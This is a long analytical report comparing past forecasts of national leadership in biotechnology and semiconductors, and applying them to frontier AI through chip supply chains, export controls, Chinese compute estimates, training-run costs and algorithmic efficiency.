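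Japan's skill in production was still useful. OTA found in 1991 that Japanese companies were successfully using biotechnology to make amino acids and industrial enzymes. Kyowa Kirin, whose parent businesses included an amino-acid producer and a brewer, created five of the drugs that Okuyama studied, more than any other Japanese company. Three were antibodies, each the first drug of its kind, which the company developed with university scientists. OTA was right that fermentation companies could become serious drug developers, but few did, and it took decades.

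The United States kept the advantages that OTA had identified, including public research, risk capital and broad patent protection. OTA had warned that the country's position could weaken if government funding for basic biology continued to fall. By 1990 the federal government was spending more than $3.4 billion a year on research related to biotechnology, although that figure uses a wider definition than the 1983 figure. Grabowski and Wang add two advantages of the American market. New drugs sold at higher prices there than in Europe or Japan, and laws passed in 1992 and 1997 helped speed up approvals. High prices probably made investors more willing to back American start-ups, but they also rewarded foreign companies that sold in America, so they do not by themselves explain why so many of the inventors were American.

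### The second assessment, Germany and the Asian states

*Biotechnology in a Global Economy* (1991) returned to the subject for OTA and covered sixteen countries. It still ranked the United States first but said the others had become difficult to rank, because biotechnology had spread into several industries and many of the companies were multinational. By 1988 the United States had 403 companies devoted to biotechnology, far more than any other country, though most of the 403 were losing money. Japan's industry ministry had achieved less than many had expected, and OTA now thought that company strategy would influence Japanese investment more than government plans would.

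OTA's new explanation was simpler than the list of ten factors. To compete fully, a country needed a strong research base and an industry able to turn research into products. OTA still considered government targeting one of the least important influences. Kevin O'Connor, who directed the study, said in Eisner's *Report Cites Threats To U.S. Leadership In Biotechnology* that "money without innovative science doesn't cut it." OTA expected countries that lacked either the research base or the industry to stay out of serious competition in the near future. This forecast held up well for a decade. Of the 71 biotechnology drugs that Grabowski and Wang counted for 1993–2003, companies from outside the United States, Japan and the European group launched only two.

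Germany had both requirements but strong public opposition to genetic engineering. In 1989 a German court stopped construction of a test plant for making insulin with genetically altered organisms, and in 1990 parliament passed a restrictive gene law. The government then changed direction, and from 1995 it ran BioRegio, a competition in which regions bid for money to build clusters of biotechnology firms. A new stock market for young companies opened in 1997. By about 2000 Germany had more biotechnology firms than Britain.

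Steven Casper found in *Creating Silicon Valley in Europe* (2007) that many of these firms sold research tools and services to other companies instead of developing their own drugs. This work was less risky and suited employees who expected to stay with one employer. Hall and Soskice's theory would predict this specialisation, but not the rapid growth in the number of start-ups. The new stock market closed in 2003 after share prices collapsed, which left young firms without an important source of money. Yet BioNTech, a start-up founded in Mainz in 2008, later developed with Pfizer the first COVID-19 vaccine that American and European regulators authorised. A forecaster who wrote off German start-ups in 2003 would have been right about most of them but would have missed BioNTech, the most important.

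South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had also chosen biotechnology as a strategic industry by 1991. In *Betting on Biotech* (2011), the political scientist Joseph Wong explained why these governments found it harder than electronics. Officials could help a company master a technology that already worked abroad, because they knew what success would look like. In biotechnology they could not tell which research would lead to a product, or when, and the commercial results had been disappointing. South Korea has since done better in the parts of the industry where companies can follow existing products. In *The Changing Landscape of Global Biopharmaceutical Leadership, 2004–2024*, Feyman, O’Brien and Campbell (2026) credit Korean companies with 6.3 percent of the drugs they counted. Their count includes close copies of existing biological drugs.

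### China's rise

Feyman and his co-authors, who work for an American industry research body, counted 2,596 drugs by where the companies that developed them are headquartered. China's record is the most surprising in that count.

| Home of the developer | Share of drugs first launched in 2004 | Share of drugs first launched in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Europe | 26.7% | 20.7% |
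| China | 1.7% | 26.2% |

Chinese companies did particularly well in biological drugs, developing 16.6 percent of them over the whole period but only 5.5 percent of conventional small-molecule drugs. China also became a place where companies launched drugs first, and 56 percent of the cancer drugs that appeared in 2024 went on sale there before anywhere else.

These figures show a large increase in activity but are a weaker measure of originality, because they include new formulations of old drugs as well as the close copies. When Feyman and colleagues looked only at drugs with new active ingredients, they found a similar trend in where drugs first went on sale. Japan's experience is still a reason for caution. In the 1980s, a simple count of new drugs would have put Japan level with the United States, but most of the Japanese drugs never sold widely abroad.

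Drug approvals in the United States are a harder test, and China had not passed it by 2022. Okuyama identified 269 originators of the drugs that the US regulator approved in 2017–22. The United States had 148, Europe 75, Japan 26, and China and all other countries together only 20. But approvals lag several years behind research, so most drugs that Chinese laboratories discovered in the late 2010s would be missing from this count.

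Licensing deals can reveal foreign demand earlier. In December 2022 the American company Summit agreed to pay $500 million upfront for rights to ivonescimab, a cancer antibody from the Chinese company Akeso. In a large trial reported in 2024, lung cancer patients who took it went a median of 11.1 months before their disease progressed or they died, compared with 5.8 months for patients on Merck's Keytruda, one of the world's best-selling drugs. All the patients were in China, so the trial did not show how well the drug would work elsewhere. But an American company had already risked a large sum on a Chinese discovery, and few Japanese drugs of the 1980s had attracted that kind of investment.

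The innovation-system studies of biotechnology did not predict any of this. In 1984 OTA described seven countries besides its main six, including Brazil and the Soviet Union but not China. China was also not among the sixteen countries OTA covered in 1991. The agency had chosen its main competitors partly for their existing strength in biology and older forms of biotechnology, which was a reasonable way to identify rivals over the next ten years but worked poorly for looking forty years ahead.

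The ten factors themselves could have accounted for China's rise. Feyman and colleagues suggest that China benefited from more public research money, faster reviews of new drugs and a network of public hospitals that makes it easier to recruit patients for trials. OTA placed research funding in its top tier and regulation in its middle one, but Feyman and colleagues did not test whether either caused the rise.

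A forecaster in the mid-2010s would have had conflicting evidence. *Role of global public sector research in discovering new drugs and vaccines* credits Chinese public institutions with two drug discoveries, compared with 293 for American ones and 14 for Japanese ones. On that record, China looked like a minor competitor. Yet China spent $187 billion on academic research in 2010–16, more than any other country in the comparison except the United States. Spending was the better indicator of China's rise, but the same figures would have ranked Japan third, with more than five times Switzerland's spending.

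## Whether the record beats simple rules and carries over to AI

Forecasts based on national innovation systems are only worth making if they do better than methods that ignore the system. One such method is to predict that today's leading countries will still lead at the later date (the persistence rule). Another is to rank countries by size, using total GDP or total research spending.

### The forecasts against two simple rules

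The table compares these rules with four earlier forecasts.

| Date and question | Structural forecast | Persistence rule | GDP rule | Actual leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984: biotechnology drugs, 1993–2003 | United States, though Japan might overtake it | Too few products to say | United States | United States |
| 1989: chip sales, 1997 | Japan, unless American firms consolidate | Japan | United States | United States |
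| 1998: chip sales, 2020 | The American lead may not last | United States | United States | United States |
| 1999: patents per person, 2005 | Japan | United States | United States | Japan |

The GDP rule is right three times out of four, the structural forecasts twice, and the persistence rule once in three attempts. The United States had the largest economy and the largest research budget throughout, so a rule based on either GDP or total research spending could only have picked the United States. In 1980, the GDP and persistence rules would both have wrongly predicted that the United States would lead in chips in 1989.

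Structure helped a little more with the places below first. Ranked by GDP in 1984, the five foreign countries in OTA's biotechnology forecast were Japan, West Germany, France, Britain and Switzerland. The correlation between that order and the biotechnology drugs of 1993–2003 is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12.5) / (5 × 24) = 0.375,

compared with 0.625 for OTA's own ranking. OTA's whole advantage comes from placing Switzerland fourth instead of fifth, when it actually came second.

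Ranking countries by public spending on biotechnology research would have given a different order, with Japan third at best. OTA put the Japanese government's spending at $67 million in 1983, probably slightly less than West Germany's or Britain's. This ranking would have been wrong for the number of biotechnology drugs but right for first-in-class drugs, where Japanese companies trailed both German and British ones.

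Porter and Stern's patent projection did no better overall than a persistence rule, which assumes the ranking stays the same. For the five countries at the top of the Innovation Index in 1995, the projected order for 2005 and the unchanged 1995 order both have a correlation of 0.7 with the actual 2005 order. However, the projection predicted Finland's rise, which a persistence rule cannot do.

South Korea is the best case for forecasting from the structure of innovation systems. A forecaster using Freeman's account of Japan could have identified South Korea as a future leader in memory chips, but one relying on persistence or GDP would not have. China is a counterexample, because its GDP and research spending in the 2000s were better predictors than its low place in broad innovation rankings.

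### Larger tests on exports and patents

A few famous forecasts are not enough to settle the question, but economists have run similar tests on thousands of products. In *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning*, Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which products a country would begin to export competitively within five years, considering only those it barely exported at the start. The standard structural method treats two products as related if the same countries tend to export both, and predicts that a country will move into products related to those it already makes. The simple alternative ranks the candidate products by how much of each the country already exports.

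Among each method's 1,000 most confident predictions, the simple alternative was right more than twice as often as the standard method. A machine-learning method that looked at combinations of many products did better than both. In *Product Progression*, Albora, Pietronero and colleagues (2021) found a similar result and concluded that the important thing to forecast is the start of new products. Structure therefore seems to contain information about newcomers, but extracting it took data on many countries and products, and frontier AI has only two successful countries and one product.

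Structure also helps to forecast economic growth. In *Optimizing Economic Complexity* (2025), initial income alone accounts for 9 percent of the variation in countries' growth over a decade, and adding the structure of their exports raises this to 19–23 percent. But a country can grow quickly without approaching the technological frontier.

A country's past specialisation predicts its later specialisation less reliably over longer periods. *Do export and technological specialisation patterns co-evolve* (Laursen, 2000) compared the fields in which 19 rich countries patented between 1971 and 1991. Over about nine years, earlier specialisation predicted later specialisation in 29 of 38 comparisons. Over eighteen years, it did so in only 9 of the 19 countries, and in none of the five that Laursen classed as catching up.

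He also estimated how much of a specialisation carried over from one three-year period to the next, with 1 meaning no change. The figure was 0.83 for communications equipment and semiconductors and 0.64 for pharmaceuticals. These figures describe what a country is relatively good at, not whether it leads. Still, they suggest that a three-year forecast for AI should start by assuming that current positions will persist, and use structure mainly to identify countries that might rise.

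### The recurring error

The forecasters who failed most clearly assumed that a country's strength in one generation of technology would carry over to the next. The MIT commission and Cantwell assumed this about Japanese manufacturing just as the value in chips was moving to design. OTA, more cautiously, assumed it about Japan's skill in fermentation. The persistence rule fails in the same way whenever the technology changes.

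The earlier shift from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits had a different result. Langlois and Steinmueller describe how the large American companies that led in vacuum tubes lost their position. By 1975, RCA was the only one still among the ten largest American chip sellers. The United States kept its lead because newer firms such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild replaced the older ones. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a country could replace its leading firms if the technology changed, as well as how strong those firms are now.

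Any score for these forecasts is uncertain because it depends on choices made in hindsight about when to judge each forecast and which industries to include. The MIT commission's warning looks wrong in 1997 but would have looked right in 1990, and changing that one date would put the structural forecasts ahead of the GDP rule, three to two. Chips attracted so many forecasts because the leading country was changing, so a sample that included industries with a stable leader would make persistence look better.

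A list of well-known forecasts probably also makes economists of the 1980s look worse than they were, because people remember alarming predictions more readily. Langlois and Steinmueller say that few people disagreed with the gloomy view of American chipmaking in that decade, but they name a 1988 book as an exception. Langlois was its lead author, and Nelson was one of his co-authors.

### Why some technologies suit latecomers

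If a country's strengths do not automatically carry over to a new technology, a forecaster needs to know which properties of a technology favour which countries. The economist Franco Malerba studied this one industry at a time. His "sectoral system of innovation" consists of the firms, users, universities and rules around an industry, and the kind of knowledge the industry depends on. Leaders are hard to catch in industries where new work builds closely on old work or patents keep imitators out, and easier to catch where a newcomer can buy or learn most of what it needs.

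Malerba and the South Korean economist Keun Lee added the idea of windows of opportunity, moments when a latecomer has an unusual chance to catch up. A new technology, a shift in demand or a change in government policy can open one. The chip industry had all three, in the new generations of memory, the spread of the personal computer and the 1986 trade agreement. However, Malerba and Lee stress in *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers* (2021) that catch-up is not deterministic. Forecasters can use their theory to identify what kind of event to watch for, but not to predict when it will come or who will take advantage of it.

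Lee's own work offers something easier to measure. In *Capability Failure and Industrial Policy to Move beyond the Middle-Income Trap* (Lee, 2013), he recommends that latecomers specialise in technologies with a short cycle time, meaning that existing knowledge soon becomes obsolete. Researchers estimate this from the average age of the patents that new patents cite:

cycle time = average of (application year of the citing patent − application year of the cited patent)

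A 1990 patent that cites patents from 1986, 1984 and 1982 has an average lag of six years. Where the lag is short, latecomers have less old knowledge to master and new openings appear more often.

Lee illustrates this with the choice South Korea and Taiwan faced in the mid-1980s between semiconductors, which have a short cycle, and pharmaceuticals, which have a long one. He thinks neither country would have done as well with pharmaceuticals, but admits that this is "an ex-post judgment". His broader evidence is that the patents of South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore shifted towards short-cycle technologies from about that time, and that this was associated with faster growth.

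Later results were mixed. *A dynamic multi-sector analysis of technological catch-up* (Rosiello and Maleki, 2021) studied patents in three energy industries from 1980 to 2016. Shorter cycles helped latecomers in solar power and in oil and gas extraction but not in wind power, where European firms strengthened their position as cycles shortened. Wind turbines have many interdependent parts, and the leading firms controlled the knowledge of how to combine them. This kind of complexity slowed catch-up in all three industries. Rapid change can also leave latecomers less time to learn.

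### Chips, biotechnology and frontier AI compared

Five properties help show which industry's record is the better guide to AI. Most of the chip and biotechnology figures below come from the period of the original forecasts. The cost of DeepSeek's V3 is based on an assumed chip rental price of $2 an hour. The cost of GPT-5 is twenty times the V3 figure, in line with Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's computation. Both costs cover only the training run. The evidence on universities comes from SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a Stanford University research brief, and the evidence on chip suppliers comes from Yang (2025), in *The First Compute Arms Race*.

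| Property | Chips | Biotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital per project | High: $100 million from Taiwan's government towards TSMC's first factory | High: about $87 million to get a drug approved in the United States in the early 1980s | High and rising: about $6 million for V3, perhaps $110 million for GPT-5 |
| Speed of obsolescence | Fast: a new memory generation about every three years, 1976–85 | Slow: about ten years to develop a drug | Very fast: a new record-holder about every eight weeks, 2024–26 |
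| Reliance on university science | Fairly low: much early know-how spread from Bell Labs and Fairchild, both company laboratories | High: 61% of American companies' new drugs came from universities or small biotechnology firms | Lower in the United States, where a few large firms dominate AI patents; higher in China, where universities are prominent |
| Ease of copying | Hard: SMIC reached 7 nanometres five years after TSMC | Hard: much of the knowledge is written down, but patents protect it | Easier: Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, 2023–25 |
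| Suppliers at each stage | Moderate: 16 memory makers in 1979; ten firms had 93% of sales in 1996 | Many: over 100 new American firms and 150 established Japanese ones by 1984 | Few: three American firms had the best models in late 2026, and Nvidia was the default chip supplier in 2025 |

Frontier AI looks more like chips than biotechnology, especially in how quickly its products become obsolete, so the chip record should count for more. That record suggests that a latecomer with large firms and plenty of capital can catch up quickly, and that the leader can change when a different product becomes important. *National Innovation Systems and Alternative Pathways for Latecomers* (Lee, 2024) also places China in the same catch-up group as South Korea and Taiwan. On cycle time alone, China should be able to stay close to the United States.

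The comparison with Samsung in the 1980s fails because Samsung had more suppliers to choose from. It could license technology from Micron, one of several companies that knew how to make memory. According to Yang, the only real alternatives to Nvidia's AI chips in March 2025 came from other American companies, although Huawei was developing its own. Because the few suppliers are concentrated in the United States, the US government can hold back a rival in a way that no single government could in memory.

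A latecomer may not need to master old models, but rapid obsolescence means it has to pay for a new one every few months, a cost that Lee's measure leaves out. France's growing lag is consistent with this. A short cycle therefore probably helps China, which can afford to keep spending, more than it helps a smaller country.

Universities should count for less in an AI forecast than in OTA's, except as a source of trained people. China may be a partial exception. SCCEI reports that Chinese AI inventors cite frontier research from the United States far more than Americans cite Chinese work, which suggests that China's position still depends partly on access to foreign science.

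### The early race to forecast the weather by computer

Computer weather forecasting is a useful third case because countries needed compute, talent and a willing institution at the same time. In 1950 an American team showed that the early computer ENIAC could predict the weather by solving physical equations, although a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate. Yang gives the dates when five countries first had a computer for this work and when they began using it for regular forecasts.

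| Country | First computer for the work | Regular computer forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1954 | 1954 |
| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| Britain | 1959 | 1965 |

Japan was held back by a lack of computing power. Researchers at Tokyo University were publishing on numerical weather prediction in 1950, but the weather agency had no computer of its own until 1959, and almost a dozen of the university's graduate students left for the United States. Britain also had the expertise, but its weather office preferred a more demanding type of forecast and had too little computing power to run it. In 1959 the office bought a British computer that was about forty times slower than the IBM machine Japan installed that year. Regular numerical forecasts still did not begin in Britain until a new director insisted on them in 1965.

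We would not have picked Sweden using either GDP or persistence. It was first largely because the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby returned from the United States and brought in colleagues from abroad. The government had built its own computer, the BESK, after learning that American export controls would stop it from buying one. Sweden's civilian weather institute was sceptical, so Rossby persuaded the air force to pay for the forecasts.

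Sweden's lead did not last. When the United States relaxed its export controls in the 1960s, competition from IBM helped destroy Sweden's computer industry. By the 1970s Sweden was putting resources into a joint European forecasting centre, and three of the senior people who started it had begun their careers on Rossby's project.

The United States later lost its lead in weather forecasting to Europe. By March 2025, the American weather agency's supercomputer had about a quarter of the capacity of Europe's largest forecasting supercomputer, and the agency's forecasts were less accurate than the European and British ones. Yet Yang thought the best AI weather models probably came from Google DeepMind, which counts as American under the ownership rule. Someone who looked only at the public weather services would have expected the United States to stay behind.

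## Chips, data centres and electricity

Japan and Britain had the scientists for computer weather forecasting in the 1950s but waited years for a suitable computer. A frontier AI developer now needs more than 100,000 advanced chips for one training run, and no country can make such chips without machines, parts or materials from other countries.

### From chip design to power supply

American firms design most AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has a small but growing share.

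A factory prints the design onto a disc of silicon by shining light through a pattern, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Export controls stop ASML from selling them to China. In a study of Huawei updated in September 2026, Epoch AI thought China was unlikely to have its own version of the machines before 2030.

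Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, 2026). The TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, twice as many as SMIC's best process in mass production.

The processor also needs a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM placed right beside it. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. China's CXMT is only starting to produce it in quantity. A packaging plant, usually in Taiwan, then mounts the processor and memory on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections.

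China's leverage in the chip supply chain comes from raw materials. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to manufacture semiconductors. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to China to restart shipments of key materials. China still has more to lose from a breakdown in trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times the American level.

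In the last step, a data-centre operator links the chips with a fast network and supplies them with power and cooling. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. They count more than 24 GW in China, about 15 GW in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, and about 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. These totals include data centres for ordinary cloud services.

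China therefore has more than 40 percent as much data-centre capacity as the United States but only about 14 percent as much AI compute, which suggests that it is short of chips rather than buildings or power. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's rapid construction of power plants as a way to narrow the gap. Electricity could become more important as data centres grow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the largest AI system of 2030 would need 9 GW, and the London institute Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck by then, even for the United States.

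### National shares of AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The estimate relies mostly on customs records. Nearly every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, so trade records show where most of them went next. Epoch AI then adds the chips China makes for itself. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China had about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models.

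Smuggling makes estimates of China's compute uncertain. Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a total of about 2.7 million, including Western cloud services that Chinese firms use. A second estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do, came to 2.8 million, but its author says it involved a good deal of guessing.

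Companies also own AI chips outside their home countries. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, some of it outside the United States. Most frontier developers rent their chips, so the company that owns a chip is often not the one using it.

National totals also do not show whether the chips are in one place. Chips constantly exchange results during a training run, so training works best on a single cluster. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the more than 60 largest AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026 were in China.

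### What a frontier training run needs

The leading American developers do not publish how much computation their models take, so any figure for 2026 is an estimate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 7 × 10²⁵ operations on Epoch AI's speculative figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the growth in training computation for the most notable models at 4.1 times a year since 2010. Fifteen months of growth at that rate gives

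7 × 10²⁵ × 4.1^1.25 ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ operations

for a model released in November 2026. DeepSeek's reported figures for V3 work out at about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations for each hour that one H800 chip ran, and the H800 has the same processing power as the H100. At that efficiency, the run would take about 330 million chip-hours, or 150,000 H100s working for 90 days.

Renting 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about three months at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $660 million. A developer could instead buy 60,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips for about $2.4 billion, at roughly $40,000 each, excluding the building and network. An H100 server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so the servers for 150,000 H100s would need about 190 megawatts (MW), plus power for cooling. All these figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

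They also cover only the final training run. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Some of that went on serving customers, but experiments and earlier versions of models also need many chips.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table splits that total according to the shares since 2022, then divides each part by 150,000.

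| Location | Share of AI compute | H100-equivalents | Frontier runs possible at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 14.4 million | 96 |
| China | 10% | 2 million | 13 |
| All other countries | 18% | 3.6 million | 24 |

Song and colleagues count 32 countries with AI data centres. The 30 besides the United States and China would average 120,000 H100-equivalents each, which is too few for a run of this size. At most 24 of them could host one, and only if those 24 divided all the chips outside the United States and China equally. Since a few countries have far more than the average, the number that could host a run is probably well under a dozen, even if each could combine all its chips and stop all other work on them.

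A frontier training run of late 2026 would take six years on Japan's public supercomputer, ABCI 3.0. The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has more than a million H100-equivalents and could finish the same run in about 12 days.

### Export controls and Chinese chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the main purpose of restricting chips was to limit China's progress in AI. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for Chinese customers, including the H800 that DeepSeek used, and Washington banned their export to China in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

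US policy then became less consistent. In 2025 the government blocked the H20, another chip designed for China, and allowed it again a few months later. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. By then the Chinese government was limiting imports too. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so the stored chips could support four frontier runs at once.

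They also amount to two-thirds of what Huawei will produce in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips this year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. By that measure, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. The best version of Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950 compares better on memory. It may move data as quickly per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which helps when memory limits how fast a model answers users.

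Huawei also depends on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. About 240,000 of this year's chips contain Chinese HBM, and another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei already cannot meet demand at home and has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

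Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows how the shortage affects a single site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much heat they could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 MW, and three of them were already running. From Huawei's sales figures, Cottier and Bye inferred that these three contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 percent interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

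Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, although it is one of the largest AI sites in China. Of the other sites Epoch AI examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed it. A frontier training run of late 2026 would take about five and a half months at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the computers' power at 170 MW, or more than 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.3 for a real H100 and its share of the server. China can supply the extra electricity, but not yet enough chips. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still slightly less than a frontier run needs today.

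DeepSeek's experience suggests that software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's, so developers get less performance from each chip than its specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis reported that the attempt delayed DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still used Western chips to generate most of the text its models produced for users.

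### Have the controls worked?

One reading of this record is that the controls are holding China back. Smugglers would not have brought in hundreds of thousands of chips if Chinese firms could buy equally good ones at home. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. The limit on lithography machines also keeps SMIC from printing denser chips, so Huawei has to use more silicon and connect more chips together.

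On the other reading, the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Huawei's production has nearly doubled in a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its monthly output of HBM wafers from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. By October 2025, Chinese chips were running some popular models and beginning to train others, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters on a domestic cluster of 50,000 chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If the claim is true, China has made a lot of progress since DeepSeek's failed attempt. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200s also fits this reading, since keeping them out leaves more demand for Huawei's chips.

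Both can be true over different periods. Over the next three years the shortage should matter more, because China's chip industry is growing from a small base. Even on very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. It is also unclear how much of the Chinese industry's growth the controls caused, since China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022.

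China was still within the twelve-month limit in late 2026, so the controls have not pushed it out. But stockpiled memory and smuggled chips had weakened the controls, so the capability lag does not yet show how well they work. The stockpile is running out, which will make 2027 a better test unless Beijing lets in the H200s from Hong Kong.

### Hosting compute and controlling it

A country can host a large data centre without having a say in what runs there. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the activities of a country's own firms from those on its territory. Swiss firms hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one is located in Switzerland. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern, with one position held by its firms and four located on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of presence proves that the government has control.

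A state that buys chips can decide who uses them, but it has to replace them every few years to keep up, and each purchase of advanced American chips depends on US export policy. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes American officials' interest in technology that reports where an exported chip is. The technology is mainly meant to detect smuggling, but it would also make it harder for a buyer to move its chips without the US government noticing.

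Renting out land and power gives a state less control. The tenant usually owns the chips and chooses the work, while the host collects rent and taxes and may negotiate a share of the capacity. Chatham House sees "partial sovereignty gains" in such projects, even when foreign firms build them. The United Arab Emirates obtained access to American compute by accepting export controls and limits on working with China. A host could cut off the electricity in a dispute, but that would not give it an AI model. Hosting may also make a country a target. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may attack data centres to harm their rivals.

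Renting chips does not in itself handicap a developer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. But unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, a French or Japanese developer that rents from an American cloud company also depends on a foreign government. A forecaster should therefore count the compute that a country's own developers can use, excluding capacity reserved for foreign customers, and note which government could withdraw it.

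### Whether better algorithms can replace chips

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text to a given standard had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

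Running finished models has also become much more efficient. Prabhakar and colleagues cite a fall of more than 280-fold from late 2022 to late 2024 in the cost of querying a model at a fixed level of performance. More recently, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. These savings make it cheaper to serve users but are weaker evidence of what it costs to train a new frontier model.

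For a country trying to stay within twelve months of the frontier, the two trends in training combine. It has to match last year's best model, which took about a quarter as much computation as this year's, and it can use a further year of better algorithms:

150,000 ÷ 4.1 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 13,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days.

This is only about twice the processing power of Japan's ABCI 3.0. If only the chips for the final run mattered, several more countries should have met the limit by now.

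A follower can use better algorithms to make up for having fewer chips only if it knows those algorithms. Leading laboratories keep many of them secret, and rediscovering them takes skilled researchers and a lot of compute for experiments. DeepSeek's strong team did a great deal with limited hardware when it built V3, but its talent could not make up for unsuitable chips when a run on Ascend hardware failed. The leaders can also use any algorithm that a follower publishes, and they have more chips to run it on.

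Staying within the limit is harder than reaching it once. If frontier runs keep growing 4.1-fold a year and algorithms improve at the same pace as before, a follower's final run will need about 900,000 H100-equivalents by late 2029. That is a quarter of all AI compute outside the United States and China in May 2026. Growth may slow because of cost, and algorithms may improve faster. But a country with 13,000 suitable chips today and no way to obtain many more could pass the test in 2026 and fail it well before the three years are over.

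## Researchers and engineers

The people who find better algorithms usually earn a first degree in mathematics or computer science, then a doctorate, and then take a job at a university or company. They can move to another country before each step. By one common measure, half of the world's leading AI researchers now have a first degree from China, and most of them stay there.

### Where leading researchers study and work

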